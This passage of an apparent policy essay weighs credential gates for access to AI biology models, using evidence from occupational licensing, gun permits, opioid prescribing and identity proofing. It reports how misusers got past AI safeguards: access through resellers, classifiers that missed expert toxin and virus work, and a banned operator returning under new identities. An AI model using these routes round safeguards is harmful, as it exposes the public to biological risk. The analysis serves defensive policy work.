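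Gray zone users are much more like the midwives of 1900 than like dentists or accountants. Some start with very little safety training, and a short course could teach them which organisms need special containment, how to dispose of waste, when to stop an experiment and whom to call after a spill. The virologist who asked about viral shells has probably known all this for years and would gain little from another certificate, just as accountants gain little from a fifth year of college.

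This evidence supports requiring a certificate in the specific safety skills rather than a general credential. A doctorate in computational biology may involve no work with live viruses, and a dermatologist's licence doesn't show that its holder can use a containment cabinet. A technician without a degree may be better at both tasks. The certificate should probably also require some supervised practice, as South Carolina did, because an online quiz shows little about whether someone can do these tasks safely.

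Nobody can rely on reputation to prevent laboratory accidents either. A hobbyist could work carelessly for years without infecting anyone, and the neighbours who would suffer from an outbreak can't read reviews of the laboratory. A certificate would be most useful for people who work without inspections or a biosafety committee, who are also the people an AI company knows least about.

Displacement is the main risk. A hobbyist who finds the certificate too expensive or too slow can use an open-weight model instead, and will then miss the training. Let *r* be the share of accidents that training prevents among people who take it, *s* the share of users who go elsewhere, and *k* how risky those users' work becomes compared with having no gate. The certificate reduces accidents overall if

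(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) + *sk* < 1.

Suppose that training prevents 18% of accidents, the share of deaths the laws may have prevented among midwives' patients, and that users who go elsewhere become 50% more likely to have an accident. The certificate then reduces total accidents if fewer than about 26% of users leave. If leaving triples a user's risk, the limit drops to about 8%. If leaving doesn't change the risk, the certificate helps as long as anyone stays. These figures are illustrative, since no one has measured *r*, *s* or *k* for AI users.

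It isn't clear whether switching to a weaker model would make people more dangerous. The model might give worse safety advice, or none, but it might also be unable to help with the most ambitious experiments. An AI company can reduce the risk by continuing to give people without a certificate good answers to safety questions, such as how to clean up a spill. It could also keep the course free and short. A requirement that takes a weekend would drive away far fewer people than one that takes a year, and the midwifery results suggest that basic instruction can do a lot of good.

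GovAI's other proposals include containment standards for self-driving laboratories, where machines carry out experiments with little human help. The standards would set out when an experiment must stop for review. GovAI also wants insurers, investors and funders to consider biosafety before they support a project. Such checks could reach people who never apply for access to a restricted model, because even a laboratory that uses an open-weight model needs money.

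GovAI also wants a central register of AI-related accidents and near misses. Without one, nobody could tell whether a certificate works. If 100 accidents happened among untrained users and 82 among an equal number of trained ones, chance could easily explain the gap. Detecting an 18% reduction reliably would take several hundred accidents in each group, so it helps to count near misses too. The register should start before the certificate becomes compulsory, to provide a baseline. Even then, trained users may report more of their mistakes, as Kleiner and Park suspected employers of licensed electricians did, so the certificate could at first appear to cause accidents even if it prevents them.

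## Do credentials keep dangerous people out?

The midwifery laws worked mainly by making well-meaning people more careful. People who mean harm are a different problem, and a credential could help with them in three ways. The issuer could turn dangerous applicants away (screening), holders could behave well for fear of losing the credential (deterrence), or the issuer could revoke it after misconduct (removal). The evidence is strongest for screening, but the screening that seems to work is based on a person's past conduct and hardly at all on professional skill.

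### What employers infer from a licence

Many US states refuse certain licences to people with felony convictions. *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing* (Blair and Chung, 2025) collected these laws and compared how much a licence added to people's wages. Black men gained most from licences that felons can't get, particularly at small businesses and in states with "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on job application forms.

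The likely explanation is that employers who can't see an applicant's criminal record guess at it, and some guess by race. A licence closed to felons removes the need to guess, so it helps its holders most where employers would otherwise be suspicious and can't ask about records. Employers evidently treat such a licence as proof of a clean record, which is separate from skill. Wages can't show whether licence holders behave better at work.

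In the theory set out in Blair and Chung's *A Model of Occupational Licensing and Statistical Discrimination* (2020), a licence that takes no effort or expense to get screens out nobody, and one that is impossible to get screens out everybody. Between those extremes, a licence is stronger evidence about people from a group that finds it harder to get. An AI company would therefore want a credential that is much harder for malicious applicants to get than for honest ones. A ban on felons makes a credential harder to get for malicious people who have a conviction, but a doctorate takes honest and malicious biologists about the same number of years.

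Most people who might misuse a biology model probably don't have a criminal record, so a records check would miss them. Suppose 5% of honest applicants and 15% of malicious ones have a conviction that would bar them. Rejecting everyone with such a conviction would cut the odds that an approved applicant is malicious by only about 11%, because 95% of the honest applicants and 85% of the malicious ones would still get through. The check is cheap and may be worth doing anyway. But it makes more sense to check records directly, as the US government does for people who handle dangerous pathogens, than to rely on a qualification such as a doctorate in virology, which is not evidence of a clean record.

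### Permits to buy handguns

Some US states require a permit to buy a gun. These permits are a closer comparison to limits on AI access than most occupational licences are, because they restrict access to a dangerous object and are meant to protect strangers.

*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compared permit laws with laws that only require a background check at the point of sale, using data from 48 states from 1976 to 2022. Like the midwifery researchers, Siegel compared changes within each state with changes elsewhere. Laws that required a permit for every gun were associated with an 18% fall in gun homicides, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 32%. Other homicides didn't clearly change, as one would expect if the permits caused the fall. Background checks at the point of sale, without a permit, made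 no detectable difference.

Siegel suggests two reasons. Permit applicants usually have to appear in person at a law enforcement agency, whereas a shop may only have to query a federal database. Permit checks also use state databases, which are more likely to include restraining orders and lesser offences such as stalking. If Siegel is right, the benefit came from meeting an official and from a better background check. Gun buyers don't need a degree, and neither of these steps has much to do with competence.

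The evidence is weaker than the headline figure makes it seem. Only seven states adopted these permit laws during the period, and in about half of them gun homicides were already on a somewhat different trend before the law. Estimates for single states also vary a lot. OrthoAtlanta's *Gun Licensing Laws Help Keep Murders, Suicides Down* reports that a team led by Alexander McCourt found a 28% fall in Connecticut's gun homicide rate after its 1995 permit law and a 47% rise in Missouri's after it repealed its own law in 2007. Connecticut's police had also begun to make more use of their power to take guns from people who threaten others, which could explain part of the fall. An earlier study put Connecticut's reduction at 40%, but *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* notes that a second method gave a smaller figure for the same law.

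RAND (2026) has reviewed 207 studies of gun laws and reports "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce homicides. It still rates the evidence as "limited", according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). That is the lowest of the three grades RAND uses when the evidence points to an effect, below "moderate" and "supportive". By 2024, RAND had given the same grade to the evidence that permits reduce mass shootings (The Trace, 2024). These grades measure the quality of the evidence, so the effect of a law with a "limited" rating could still be large.

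RAND rates the evidence for background checks more highly. It finds moderate evidence that extending them to private sales reduces homicides, whereas Siegel found no benefit from such checks without a permit. So it isn't settled that a permit works better than a quick database search. RAND also finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce homicides, even though they involve no check on the buyer. Some of the benefit of permits may therefore come from delay, which stops people who would have acted in anger that week, but someone planning a biological attack can wait.

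Guns used in crimes in strict states often come from states with looser rules, but this doesn't seem to have cancelled the benefit of permit laws. *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States*, which covers 2000 to 2019, links these laws to fewer gun deaths both within a state and across state lines. This probably carries over only partly to AI, since people can download an open-weight model from anywhere.

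### Doctors who prescribe opioids

The fear of losing a licence should restrain people who hold one. Opioid prescribing is a natural place to look for this effect, because US clinicians must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration before they can prescribe opioids, and a doctor who loses that registration or a state medical licence loses a good income.

Mathew Kiang and colleagues studied records from a large private insurer in *Opioid prescribing patterns among medical providers in the United States, 2003-17* (2020). In 2017, the top 1% of prescribers accounted for 49% of all opioid doses and 27% of prescriptions. On average, these prescribers prescribed nearly 1,000 times as much as the middle 1%. At least half of the prescribers in the top 1% in one year were in it again the next year.

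These figures don't measure misconduct. Pain specialists and cancer doctors would appear in the top 1% year after year because their patients need large doses for a long time. The data also miss patients who paid cash, as the customers of a corrupt clinic might. But the concentration makes monitoring easier, because reviewing one prescriber in a hundred would cover about half of the doses. An AI company may find its riskiest biology requests similarly concentrated in a few accounts.

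Molly Schnell and Janet Currie found in *Addressing the Opioid Epidemic* (2018) that prescribing also varied with medical training. General practitioners from the lowest-ranked medical schools wrote nearly three times as many opioid prescriptions a year as those from the top-ranked school. Some gap remained even among doctors in the same specialty and place. Schnell and Currie think some of it came from what the schools taught, and the rest could reflect which students the schools admitted or which patients the doctors saw. These findings are evidence about doctors' judgement rather than their honesty, since poor teaching can lead an honest doctor to prescribe too freely, and a doctor who sells prescriptions may have gone to an excellent school.

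Neither study can show how well a licence works as a deterrent, because neither includes an unlicensed group for comparison. They do show that people with the same legal permission to prescribe can use it very differently.

Exclusive access can also weaken deterrence. Because only registered clinicians can prescribe opioids, their signatures are worth money, and some doctors have gone to prison for selling them. In the earlier example, the scientist's expected loss from misconduct was $100,000. A doctor who sold 50 prescriptions a day at $200 each would take in that much in ten working days. Selling that many makes detection more likely, so the threat of losing a licence probably deters large-scale dealing more than it deters an occasional favour. Requiring credentials for AI access would likewise give approved accounts a resale value, which would rise with the number of people shut out.

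### How boards discipline their members

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt, spent years watching licensing boards in Tennessee for *The Licensing Racket* (2025). Members of the profession hold most of the seats on a typical board. Allensworth found boards that were strict about who could enter the profession and about people who worked without a licence, but much more forgiving towards people who already had one. Some doctors who had abused patients or dangerously prescribed opioids kept their licences or got them back. Board members can easily sympathise with a colleague whose livelihood is at stake, and they don't meet the patients that colleague might treat in future.

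Boards reply that they depend on others to report misconduct, that the law entitles an accused doctor to a fair hearing, and that they often have too few investigators. They also point out that treatment can return a doctor with an addiction to safe practice. In a 2020 report on sexual misconduct, the Federation of State Medical Boards urged doctors and hospitals to report misconduct more reliably.

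These replies explain much of the delay, but they don't make a slow board any safer to rely on. Allensworth's evidence comes mainly from one state, and nobody can tell from watching hearings how many doctors behaved better because the board existed. But the board's delays matter to an AI company that accepts a medical licence as proof of good conduct, because a doctor whose case has been pending for two years may still have a clean entry on the public register.

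Removing offenders also works much better against repeated harms than against a single catastrophe. Suppose a reckless prescriber seriously injures four patients a year. A board that acts after two years instead of five spares twelve people. If someone uses a model to start an epidemic, taking away their access afterwards may not protect anyone. An AI company can close an account in minutes without a hearing, but this is an advantage over a licensing board only if the company notices small violations before a large one.

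### The anthrax letters and Aum Shinrikyo

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who had spent many years working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence.

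Part of that evidence was genetic and linked the spores in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the science in 2011 and found the genetic results consistent with the FBI's account, but concluded that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The committee didn't review the rest of the FBI's case or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

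If the FBI was right, screening, deterrence and removal all failed. Ivins had a doctorate, lawful access and a long career to lose. He helped the FBI examine the letters early in the investigation and went on working at the laboratory for years. A panel of behavioural experts later read his psychiatric records with a court's permission and concluded that his history should have kept him from getting a security clearance. So there may have been warning signs, but checking his qualifications would not have revealed them because they were in his medical files. The select agent programme's suitability assessments came later.

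Aum Shinrikyo got its expertise by recruiting people with scientific or medical training. A chemist with a master's degree led its work on nerve agents, and a former graduate student in virology led its biological work. A heart surgeon was among the members who released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The threat of losing his medical licence can't have meant much to him, because he had already given up medicine for the cult.

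The cult's earlier biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Graduate training in a related field wasn't enough to make a working biological weapon, so a group like that might gain a great deal from a capable AI model. A rule that required only a scientific degree could have admitted the people who led both weapons programmes. They would have found it harder to honestly pass a check on their institution and purpose, though the cult also had companies it could have used as cover.

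### Anthropic's five cases

The most recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes the five biology cases that the company disclosed in September. Two involved changes that could make viruses more dangerous, one concerned how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system, and two concerned toxins. Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. At least four of the five projects had links to a state.

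They were all in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, but they got access anyway, some through resellers. Most of them would probably have met a requirement for a doctorate or a research post.

The amount of help they got depended mainly on the classifiers. The researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. In the smallpox-family case, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because the proposal was about weakening a virus. They also mostly didn't interfere with the toxin work, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were experts designing new molecules.

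Removal didn't work well either. A ban does little if the company can't recognise the same person coming back. In the case that began with the blocked chikungunya proposal, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts in May 2026. The operator of the service behind them regained access within days and later used accounts registered to new identities.

Anthropic compares its cases with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. Before that promotion, such a scientist would pass every test of competence and could honestly describe a peaceful project. The threat to a scientist's career would also encourage weapons work rather than deter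 it, because the state that runs the programme decides who gets promoted.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks the five cases may have a much more ordinary explanation than weapons work. He told the physician and journalist Céline Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that all the pathogens in question already cause disease somewhere in the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. Military involvement isn't proof of weapons work either, because the US military also pays for research on infections that threaten its troops. Koblentz said that nobody could tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. Hiding one's identity can be a sign of secret weapons work, he said, but it can also mean that a scientist wants the best tools available. Another biosecurity expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, also thought the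 cases could be legitimate researchers getting round a regional block.

Koblentz seems right about intent, and one of Anthropic's own findings supports him. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But his objection doesn't help the case for credentials, because a company can't tell from a degree whether the five researchers were harmless or some of them were working for a weapons programme. If they were all harmless, a regional rule got in the way of legitimate science, but if some weren't, their qualifications would have helped them get access.

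Koblentz would judge a case by the researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and any other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. An AI company could collect much of this when it vets an institution, but it would need a government's help to find evidence of a weapons programme. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from the cases.

### The people a rule turned away

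Nearly every attacker or suspect in these cases had scientific or medical training, but this doesn't show that credential requirements stop nobody. In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 people who would misuse a model were untrained. If a gate kept out all 90, every known case would involve someone with a credential, even though the gate had stopped nine people in ten. If those 90 would have failed anyway for lack of skill, the known cases would be the same, but the gate would have prevented no harm.

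The known cases are also unrepresentative. Investigators can find the grant applications and progress reports that scientists at institutions write, but a careful attacker working alone leaves much less evidence. Anthropic chose to publish its five cases, and Gounder points out that no US law required it to.

A count of violations is also hard to interpret without the number of people who had access. If a company found three serious violations among 30,000 approved users with doctorates and three among 3,000 without, the second group's rate would be ten times higher. To compare the rates, a company has to admit some people who have no credential but whose identity it has checked. Anthropic already admits individuals to the lowest tier of its cybersecurity programme, so it could compare violations there by applicants' qualifications. Such a study would have to use minor violations because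 serious attacks are far too rare. But people who break small rules may not resemble people who plan an attack.

Gun researchers lack similar data. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* describes how provisions that Congress has passed since 2003 keep most researchers from seeing detailed records that trace guns used in crimes. Those records had helped researchers learn how criminals got their weapons and how guns moved between states with strict gun laws and states with lenient ones. AI companies hold comparable records of whom they approved, whom they refused and whose accounts they later closed. If the companies shared these records, outside researchers could at least test whether approved users with credentials break the rules less often than those without. The records still wouldn't include people who read the requirements and never applied.

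## Do gates protect incumbents?

If AI companies published records of whom they approve and refuse, outsiders could also check whether the gates favour established businesses. Economists have long suspected that many occupational licences keep out competitors. Access rules for AI may do the same, even if they stop few attackers. Some AI developers now do their own drug research, so they may be competing with the businesses that apply to them for access.

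### The capture theory

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version of the argument in 1971. He thought industries usually get the regulation they want, because the people who gain from a rule have more reason to organise than the people who pay for it. If a licensing law raises the price of a haircut by $1, a customer who has ten haircuts a year loses $10, which is too little to justify writing to a legislator. A barber who gives 3,000 haircuts a year gains up to $3,000, and barbers have an association that can lobby for them.

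If Stigler was right, entry requirements should rise over time, existing members should be exempt from the new ones, and the profession should run the board that enforces them. The 150-hour rule for accountants fits this pattern, since it required an extra year of college for newcomers while people who had already qualified kept their licences. But the exemption doesn't prove capture. An accountant with thirty years' experience would probably learn little from another year of college, and making everyone requalify would leave many clients without an accountant.

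The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Occupational Licensing Run Wild* argues that self-interest explains US licensing laws better than public protection, partly because states license such different jobs. Minnesota licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin doesn't, and it is hard to believe that patients in Minnesota need more protection. Still, two legislatures could honestly disagree about a rule with small benefits. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) notes that only limited evidence links these differences to an occupation's political power in each state.

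Established members of a profession don't always want entry to be harder, because a firm that wants fewer competitors may also want more employees. In 2025 Ohio and several other states let people qualify as accountants with a bachelor's degree and more work experience instead of an extra year of study. The profession's main national association supported the change when accounting firms were short of recruits.

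### Who pays for a licence

Kleiner and Soltas also made the most complete estimate so far of what licensing costs society, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2023. They used data from 2015 to 2018 from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, covering about 625,000 workers in 483 occupations. About 24% of the workers held a government licence.

Kleiner and Soltas used differences in licensing between states. Arizona licenses electricians, for example, and New Mexico doesn't. They calculated the share of workers with a licence in each occupation in each state, then checked whether occupations with an unusually high share for their state also had unusual wages or employment, compared with the same occupation in other states and other occupations in the same state. Simply comparing licensed electricians with unlicensed ones would have been misleading,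 because people with licences tend to be older and better educated. As in the midwifery study, the method works only if the states' reasons for licensing didn't also affect the outcomes being measured.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of going from no licensed workers to all licensed |
| --- | --- |
| Hourly wages | +15% |
| Hours per worker | +3% |
| Number of workers | −29% |
| Average schooling | +0.4 years |
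| Entry into the occupation | About 1.1 years later |

The fall in employment is the least certain of these figures. In other versions of the calculation it ranged from 8% to 32%, and the smallest estimate, from a comparison with similar jobs in the same state, could be due to chance. Some people also answer the survey wrongly, since only about two-thirds of practical nurses said they had a licence, although nearly all of them need one. Kleiner and Soltas think errors like this make their estimates somewhat too large.

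The survey doesn't measure the quality of work, so the paper infers its value from how much customers spend. If a licence only raised prices, customers would cut back sharply, but if it also improved the work, they would cut back less. The results suggest that customers valued the improvement at about 80% of the price increase. If licensing adds $10 to the price of a job, the customer gets roughly $8 of extra value and ends up $2 worse off. This estimate is more favourable to licensing than most direct studies of quality, perhaps because some customers pay for reassurance that the work doesn't justify.

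Licensing leaves workers worse off because their higher wages repay only about 60% of what the required training costs them. It reduces the total benefit that workers and customers get from an occupation by about 12%. If that benefit were worth $100 million, workers would lose about $8.4 million and customers about $3.6 million.

Although licensing is meant to protect workers, they lose more from it than anyone else. The loss falls on those who have to pay for the training. Suppose training costs a newcomer $50,000 in fees and lost earnings, and the higher wages from licensing are worth $30,000 over a career. The newcomer loses $20,000, while someone who was already in the job and didn't have to train gains up to $30,000. Kleiner and Soltas suggest that this could explain why existing workers often support licensing, though they can't separate the two groups in their data.

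We can't tell from this evidence whether to license surgeons, because every state licenses them and there is no state without a licence to compare with. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers tend to value a licence more in occupations that more states license. They extended that pattern to occupations that every state licenses and estimated that a licence raises what customers will pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. The estimate is a sensible guess, but it goes beyond their data.

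The 12% figure is also no guide to the net loss from a biology gate, because Kleiner and Soltas assume that bad work harms only the customer. They note that this may be wrong in construction, where a badly built wall can fall on a passerby. A biology gate exists to protect third parties like that passerby. The finding about who bears the burden probably does carry over, since established users may easily meet a requirement that delays or deters newcomers.

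### Boards run by the profession

Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, published the first count of how many US licensing boards the professions control. Allensworth read the state laws behind all 1,790 boards and found that 1,515 (85%) must have a majority of members who currently practise a profession the board licenses. About 78% of the boards can write their own rules.

A profession can also have more control over its board than the law indicates. Allensworth found boards on which members of the public couldn't vote, and others where their seats were often empty. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers* adds that boards often have so few public members that they can do business with none of them present. The foundation campaigns against licensing, but its claim fits what Allensworth found.

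Professionals sit on these boards because judging a dentist's work takes expertise that most members of the public lack. But deciding who may compete with dentists is a different job from setting a standard, and it doesn't require that expertise.

The North Carolina dental board shows how the second job can go wrong. Dentists in the state were already offering teeth whitening when non-dentists began to offer it for less, and dentists complained to the board. According to a summary by the legal research service midpage, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering these competitors and related businesses to stop and warning them of criminal liability, and the competitors left the market. Six of the board's eight members were dentists, and the other two were a dental hygienist and a consumer, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners*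 (2015).

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, took action against North Carolina's dental board. The board replied that it was part of the state government, and that federal antitrust law doesn't apply to a state's own restrictions. In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a board controlled by people who work in the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it, which means the state must be able to review and overrule the board's particular decisions.

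The ruling let states choose between supervising boards run by professionals, changing the boards' membership and risking lawsuits. Allensworth reports that a wave of lawsuits followed and that officials looked for ways to protect their boards. Ten years later, the boards she watched in Tennessee for *The Licensing Racket* still consisted mostly of members of the profession, so the ruling seems to have changed the legal risk more than the boards' membership.

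This case wouldn't directly restrain an AI company, because a private company has no state immunity to lose. US law generally lets a single company choose its customers. The antitrust risk would be greater if several AI companies agreed on a common credential or, as Feldman and colleagues propose, shared lists of banned users. Competitors would then decide together whom to refuse, much as the dentists did. A shared rule that excluded small laboratories would be much harder to justify than a shared list of people who had misused a model.

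### Who got access first

Large organisations have mostly been the first to get access to the strongest biology models. Heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. The first partners included Amgen, Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher and the Allen Institute, a non-profit, so access didn't depend only on commercial size. But individual subscribers, independent researchers and foreign companies had to wait, whatever their qualifications. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 also started with US organisations.

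An AI company can end up favouring large customers without intending to. Suppose a careful review costs $5,000 in staff time. A drug company that will spend $5 million on the model is worth reviewing, but a small laboratory that will spend $3,000 isn't, even if it is perfectly safe. Large customers also have lawyers and security staff who can answer a reviewer's questions quickly.

Waiting matters because drug companies race for patents. Suppose two companies each need 12 months to find a promising molecule with their old tools, or nine months with a new model. The larger company gets the model immediately and finishes in nine months. The smaller one gets it after six months, when it is halfway through, and needs another four and a half months. It finishes six weeks after the larger company, which may already have filed the patent.

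Early access can also make later access easier. A company that has used a restricted model for two years without trouble can cite that record when it asks for more access, but a newcomer can't build such a record without first being let in. If the AI company then raises its requirements but lets early partners stay on the old terms, it recreates the exemption that Stigler's theory predicts.

Gates could also protect established AI developers. Suppose a law required every developer to run a vetting programme that costs $5 million a year. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* reports that Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, so the programme would cost it less than 0.1% of its annual revenue. A start-up with annual revenue of $10 million would have to spend half of it. Anthropic could support such a law out of sincere concern for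 safety and still benefit from it. A law could reduce this effect by covering only models that pass a danger threshold, since few small developers are likely to build such models soon.

### When the gatekeeper has its own laboratory

Anthropic decides which biologists get its strongest help, and it also does biology itself. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a copy of a Reuters story, describes the company's laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. In June, Anthropic said it would start drug programmes in areas traditional companies find financially unattractive. It has also bought the start-up Coefficient Bio, reportedly for about $400 million in stock, and appointed the chief executive of the drug company Novartis to its board. Its head of life sciences told Reuters that the field was already among the company's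 largest investments.

Anthropic isn't the only AI developer in this position. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs.

Anthropic's own programmes include work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Suppose the virologist who asked about viral shells works for a company developing a gene therapy for the same disease. To get the biology safeguards relaxed, the company would have to tell Anthropic what it is working on. Anthropic would then decide whether and when the company gets the model, while Anthropic's own researchers already use Claude for drug discovery. Other drug companies face a similar problem, because they need approval from a business that the chief executive of Novartis, a competitor, helps to oversee.

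There is no public evidence that Anthropic has refused or delayed an applicant to protect its own research, and it has less incentive to exclude competitors than the North Carolina dentists did. The dentists earned nothing from a competitor who stayed in business, whereas Anthropic sells its models to its potential competitors. Its customers include nine of the ten largest drug companies, according to pharmaphorum, and it would be foolish to risk their business for drugs that may never reach the market. A small company working on a rare disease has less protection, because Anthropic would lose little revenue by refusing it and may be more interested in its field.

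Customers may worry more about what Anthropic learns from them than about being refused. Two people familiar with its efforts told Reuters that this worry gives it a trust problem, and The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that many businesses are wary of giving their data to the major AI developers. These developers want more data from biotech companies to improve their models. Vetting and monitoring add to the worry because they give the developer a reason to ask about a customer's plans and read some of its conversations.

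Specialist companies that build AI tools for drug research could be the most exposed. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, thinks they have little time to show they offer something the big AI developers can't build or buy. A specialist that builds its product on a restricted model would need a competitor's permission to keep selling it.

### What the companies offer in reply

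Anthropic's first answer, given to Reuters, is that it isn't "competing with pharma and biotech companies". Deutscher infers that Anthropic may license its discoveries to drug companies instead of selling medicines itself. That would reassure a large drug company looking for molecules to license, but not a start-up hoping to license its own molecule to the same buyer. Anthropic's focus on neglected diseases doesn't help much either, because the few groups already working on them are often academics and small companies.

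AI companies can also make access cheaper. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 one-year Claude seats for scientists around the world. Standard seats are free, and seats with five times the usage cost $15 a month. A graduate student in a poor country may benefit more than anyone at Amgen. But the seats are for people at academic and non-profit research institutions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, so an independent researcher or a start-up with five employees doesn't qualify. A virologist with a free seat would still need separate approval to have the biology safeguards relaxed. A laboratory that reorganises its work around a free tool will also be in a weak position if the price goes up after a year.

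When a third party sponsors researchers, the AI company's sales staff have less say in who gets access. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 partners in a programme that gives researchers free credits. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense should also help some teams that serve the public. Sponsorship works best for projects that a funder already recognises as important. Someone with an odd idea and no connections has to persuade the foundation first and then the AI company. Foundations also tend to know the established laboratories best, so well-known researchers may keep their advantage under sponsorship.

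The remaining reply is that Anthropic tells scientists on its team plan that "your research data stays yours". Ownership is worth having, but it doesn't settle who inside Anthropic may read the data, or whether the staff who review applications talk to the staff who choose drug projects. Even if nobody passed on a document, a reviewer who saw ten applications about the same protein would learn that it was promising. To make the promise convincing, Anthropic would have to keep the two groups apart, limit what reviewers can record, and let an outside auditor check the access logs. Its plan to store some customers' prompts on infrastructure those customers control would help protect their conversations but not their applications.

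### Safeguards from licensing reform

Over decades, licensing reformers have produced many more proposals for solving this problem than tests of those proposals, so AI companies would have to adopt them with only partial evidence that they work.

The most common proposal is to put outsiders on the board. North Carolina's dental board had one consumer member and still sent the letters, which suggests that one outsider isn't enough. An AI company that appointed outside members would need to give them votes, fill empty seats quickly and bar the board from making decisions without them. It should choose people who understand biosafety but have no stake in a drug company. They wouldn't have time to read every application, but they could approve the admission rules and review a sample of decisions.

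States can also let someone above the licensing board overrule it. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing* recommends that governors seek the power to review licensing rules, which Mississippi's governor already has. The equivalent at an AI company would be an appeal to someone who doesn't report to the sales or drug research teams. Applicants for government approval to handle dangerous pathogens already have a right of appeal. An appeal process would matter most to small applicants, because a large customer can call its account manager if it is refused.

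Published refusal rates would show whether gates might be protecting incumbents. Suppose an AI company approves 90% of large drug companies and 50% of small laboratories. The gap could be entirely fair if the small laboratories have worse security. To find out, the company could ask a second reviewer to judge a sample of applications with the names, sizes and expected spending removed. If approvals of small laboratories rose to 70% and those of large companies stayed at 90%, about half of the gap would have come from reviewers knowing those details. The company should also publish waiting times, since a six-month delay can do much of the same harm as a refusal.

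Idaho, Nebraska and Ohio have passed sunset laws, under which licensing rules come up for review after a set time. An AI company could review each restriction every year and drop it if freely available models gave equally good answers. It should be more careful than a state about letting rules lapse automatically, because accidentally lifting a restriction on dangerous virology could be a disaster, whereas little happens if a licence for hair braiders lapses. A better default would be to keep the restriction in place while an outside panel decides. Early partners should also have to reapply under the current rules rather than keep an old exemption forever.

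An AI company could avoid much of the conflict by having an independent body read its competitors' applications instead. That body would examine the applicant's research plans and tell the company only whether to grant access and for what broad type of work. This would protect the plans of the virologist's employer better than a promise from Anthropic could. The body would need biologists on its staff, but if it hired mostly from the large drug companies, it could end up with the same bias as the dental board.

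## Can credentials be verified online?

Whoever reads the applications for restricted access, an AI company or an outside body, has to decide which claims in them to believe. Suppose the virologist who asked about viral shells applies online, with a doctorate from a foreign university and a research post at a gene therapy company. The AI company can rely on these credentials only if all of the following are true:

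- The applicant is a real person using their own name.
- The doctorate and the post are genuine.
- They belong to the applicant, not to someone else with the same name.
- The applicant still holds the post.
- The applicant is the person now using the account.

If each of the five statements is true for 95% of approved accounts, independently of the others, then all five are true for about 77% of accounts (0.95<sup>5</sup>). Raising one of the rates to 99% increases that total to only about 81%, while raising all five to 99% increases it to about 95%.

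The assumption of independence is probably wrong, since a stolen identity can make several statements false at once. With the same 95% figures, the total could range from 75%, if no account failed in more than one way, to 95%, if the same accounts failed in every way. Most failures would be harmless, such as a scientist who changed jobs last month. But an attacker will look for the weakest check, so an average over mostly honest applicants can't show how many attackers would get through.

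### Is the applicant a real person?

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, set out three levels of identity proofing. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* gives the details:

| Level | Evidence | How the service links the evidence to the applicant | Where |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One document or digital account | For example, a code sent to a confirmed address, or a face comparison | Online or in person |
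| 2 | One document with a verifiable digital signature, or two others, at least one of them strong | For example, a face comparison, or a code posted to a confirmed home address | Online or in person |
| 3 | As for level 2 | A comparison with the applicant's face or another biometric, plus a biometric sample that the service keeps | In person, or at a supervised kiosk |

Either an electronic passport or a driving licence with an employee card can be enough evidence for level 2. The service must also confirm the applicant's details by comparing them with a reliable source or, if the passport's issuer digitally signed them, by checking that signature. NIST defines the levels by procedure, so a company that follows level 2 still doesn't know what share of impostors it lets in.

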